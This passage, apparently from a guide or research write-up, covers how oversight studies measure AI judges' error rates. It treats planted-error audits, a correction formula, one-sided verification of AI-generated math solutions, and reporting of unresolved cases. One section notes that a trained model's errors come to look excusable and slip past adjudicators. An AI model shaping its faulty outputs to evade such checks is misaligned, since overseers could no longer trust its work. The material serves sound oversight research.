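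Known errors are fairly easy to create. Researchers can remove the indemnity from a sound summary, collect approvals from judges who miss the change, and submit those verdicts for adjudication. To create known legitimate disagreements, they could ask some judges to assess summaries of "the main financial risks", check that the judges did so carefully, and then show the adjudicators only the manager's original request. The adjudicators would see what looked like an ordinary disputed approval of the finance-only summary, but the researchers would know which reading the judge had used.

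With both estimates, the researchers can work backwards from the number of excused disputes:

judge errors = (t × disputes − excused disputes) ÷ (t − s)

In the worked example, *t* is 0.9, *s* is 0.5, and adjudicators excused 132 of 200 disputes. The formula gives (180 − 132) ÷ 0.4 = 120 errors, which matches the true number. The corrected error rate for the 1,000 verdicts is 12%, compared with the reported 6.8%.

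A small audit gives only a rough correction. If the researchers planted 50 errors and the adjudicators excused 25, the 95% margin on *s* would be about 14 percentage points either way. Even with *t* known exactly, the estimated number of errors could range from 89 to 185. The researchers would need to plant nearly 400 errors to reduce the margin to five points.

#### Planting the right errors

An audit can also give a precise but wrong estimate if the planted errors are easier to recognise than the real ones. In the discussion of optimised outputs, adjudicators excused 10% of plain errors and 80% of excusable-looking ones. If four out of five planted errors were plain, an audit would estimate *s* at 0.24. After training, nearly all the remaining errors look excusable, so the true value is about 0.80.

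Suppose the 200 disputes again contain 120 errors. With *s* at 0.80 and *t* at 0.9, adjudicators excuse 168 disputes. A researcher who used the audit's value of 0.24 for *s* would calculate (180 − 168) ÷ 0.66, or about 18 errors. This estimate would make the judge look far better than it is, and people would have a reason to believe the estimate because it was based on an audit.

The planted errors should therefore be, where possible, outputs from the trained model itself that later tests or closer expert review have shown to be faulty. Researchers could also have an AI model write outputs with a specified fault and keep the ones the judge approves.

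Even an audit with the right errors may show that no correction is possible. With *s* at 0.80 and *t* at 0.9, the formula divides by only 0.1, so a small mistake in either estimate changes the answer a lot. If the audit had estimated *s* at 0.85, the formula would give 240 errors in 200 disputes. Adjudicators who excuse errors almost as often as legitimate disagreements are barely telling them apart, so researchers need better evidence about each case before statistics can help.

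### Setting a limit instead of a price

Deciding how much weight to give each kind of mistake is difficult, and some researchers instead limit how often one kind occurs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-generated solutions to hard mathematical problems. Valid solutions are rare, and experts have time to read only a few candidates. The aim is therefore to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. Statisticians call this a Neyman–Pearson objective.

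If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, the number that experts must read for each valid solution they receive is

1 + (1 − p) × (share of invalid solutions passed) ÷ (p × share of valid solutions passed)

For example, suppose one candidate in 20 is valid. On a set of competition problems with the 5% limit, repeated voting by an AI model rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions, which would leave experts with about 13 candidates to read for each valid one. Nie and colleagues' method rejected 70.4%, which would leave about seven, and a version with extra training rejected 89.6%, which would leave about three. Averaged over their main tests, the method cut the number of invalid solutions experts had to read by 46%, and by 57% with the extra training.

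If adjudicators applied the limit used by Nie and colleagues, they would blame judges for at most 5% of legitimate disagreements and, within that limit, excuse as few errors as possible. This puts protecting judges first, which suits Nie and colleagues because an expert reads every solution that passes, so an error that gets through only adds to the expert's reading time. In an oversight study, usually nobody looks again at an excused verdict. If missed errors are the greater danger, researchers should reverse the limit. For example, adjudicators could excuse at most 10% of errors and, within that limit, as many legitimate disagreements as they can.

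The results also show that allowing no false rejections can stop a method from catching errors. Under that rule, the researchers' method without the extra training rejected none of the invalid competition solutions with one of the two AI models they used, so it passed every solution, valid or not. An adjudicator who must never blame a judge unfairly could likewise end up excusing the judge in every dispute.

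A limit on the share of errors excused is easier to agree on in advance than how much each kind of mistake matters. It can be set without knowing the starting odds, but it also stays the same when they change. With a limit of 10%, adjudicators may excuse 12 errors out of 120, or 120 out of 1,200. The limit also has to hold for cases the adjudicators have not yet seen, and a small trial can't guarantee this. If they excused none of 50 planted errors, their true excusal rate could still be as high as 6%, and much higher if the planted errors were easier to recognize than real ones.

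One part of the method would help under either rule. Nie and colleagues first propose specific errors, then separately check whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level problems, the same AI model was much better at assessing a named error than a whole solution (0.90 versus 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is another reason for adjudicators to check the alleged fault, such as the missing indemnity, before they consider whether the approval was reasonable.

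### What to report

Whichever rule they choose, researchers should report judge errors, supported disagreements and unresolved cases separately. If 1,000 verdicts produced 95 judge errors, 60 supported disagreements and 45 unresolved cases, the error rate would be 9.5% if none of the unresolved cases were errors and 14% if all were. This range assumes that the adjudicators classified the other cases correctly, so researchers should also publish their estimates of *s* and *t*, along with the costs or limits they set beforehand.

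Researchers could use an unresolved category as a new place to put inconvenient errors. Zhai and colleagues guard against this by publishing their 689 uncertain questions with a note on why each is uncertain and what expertise would settle it. An oversight study could do the same, recording, for example, that a dispute needs a contract lawyer or that nobody logged the judge's reading. Researchers would also have little to gain from leaving cases open if they published the upper error rate as prominently as the lower one, since each open case raises the upper rate.
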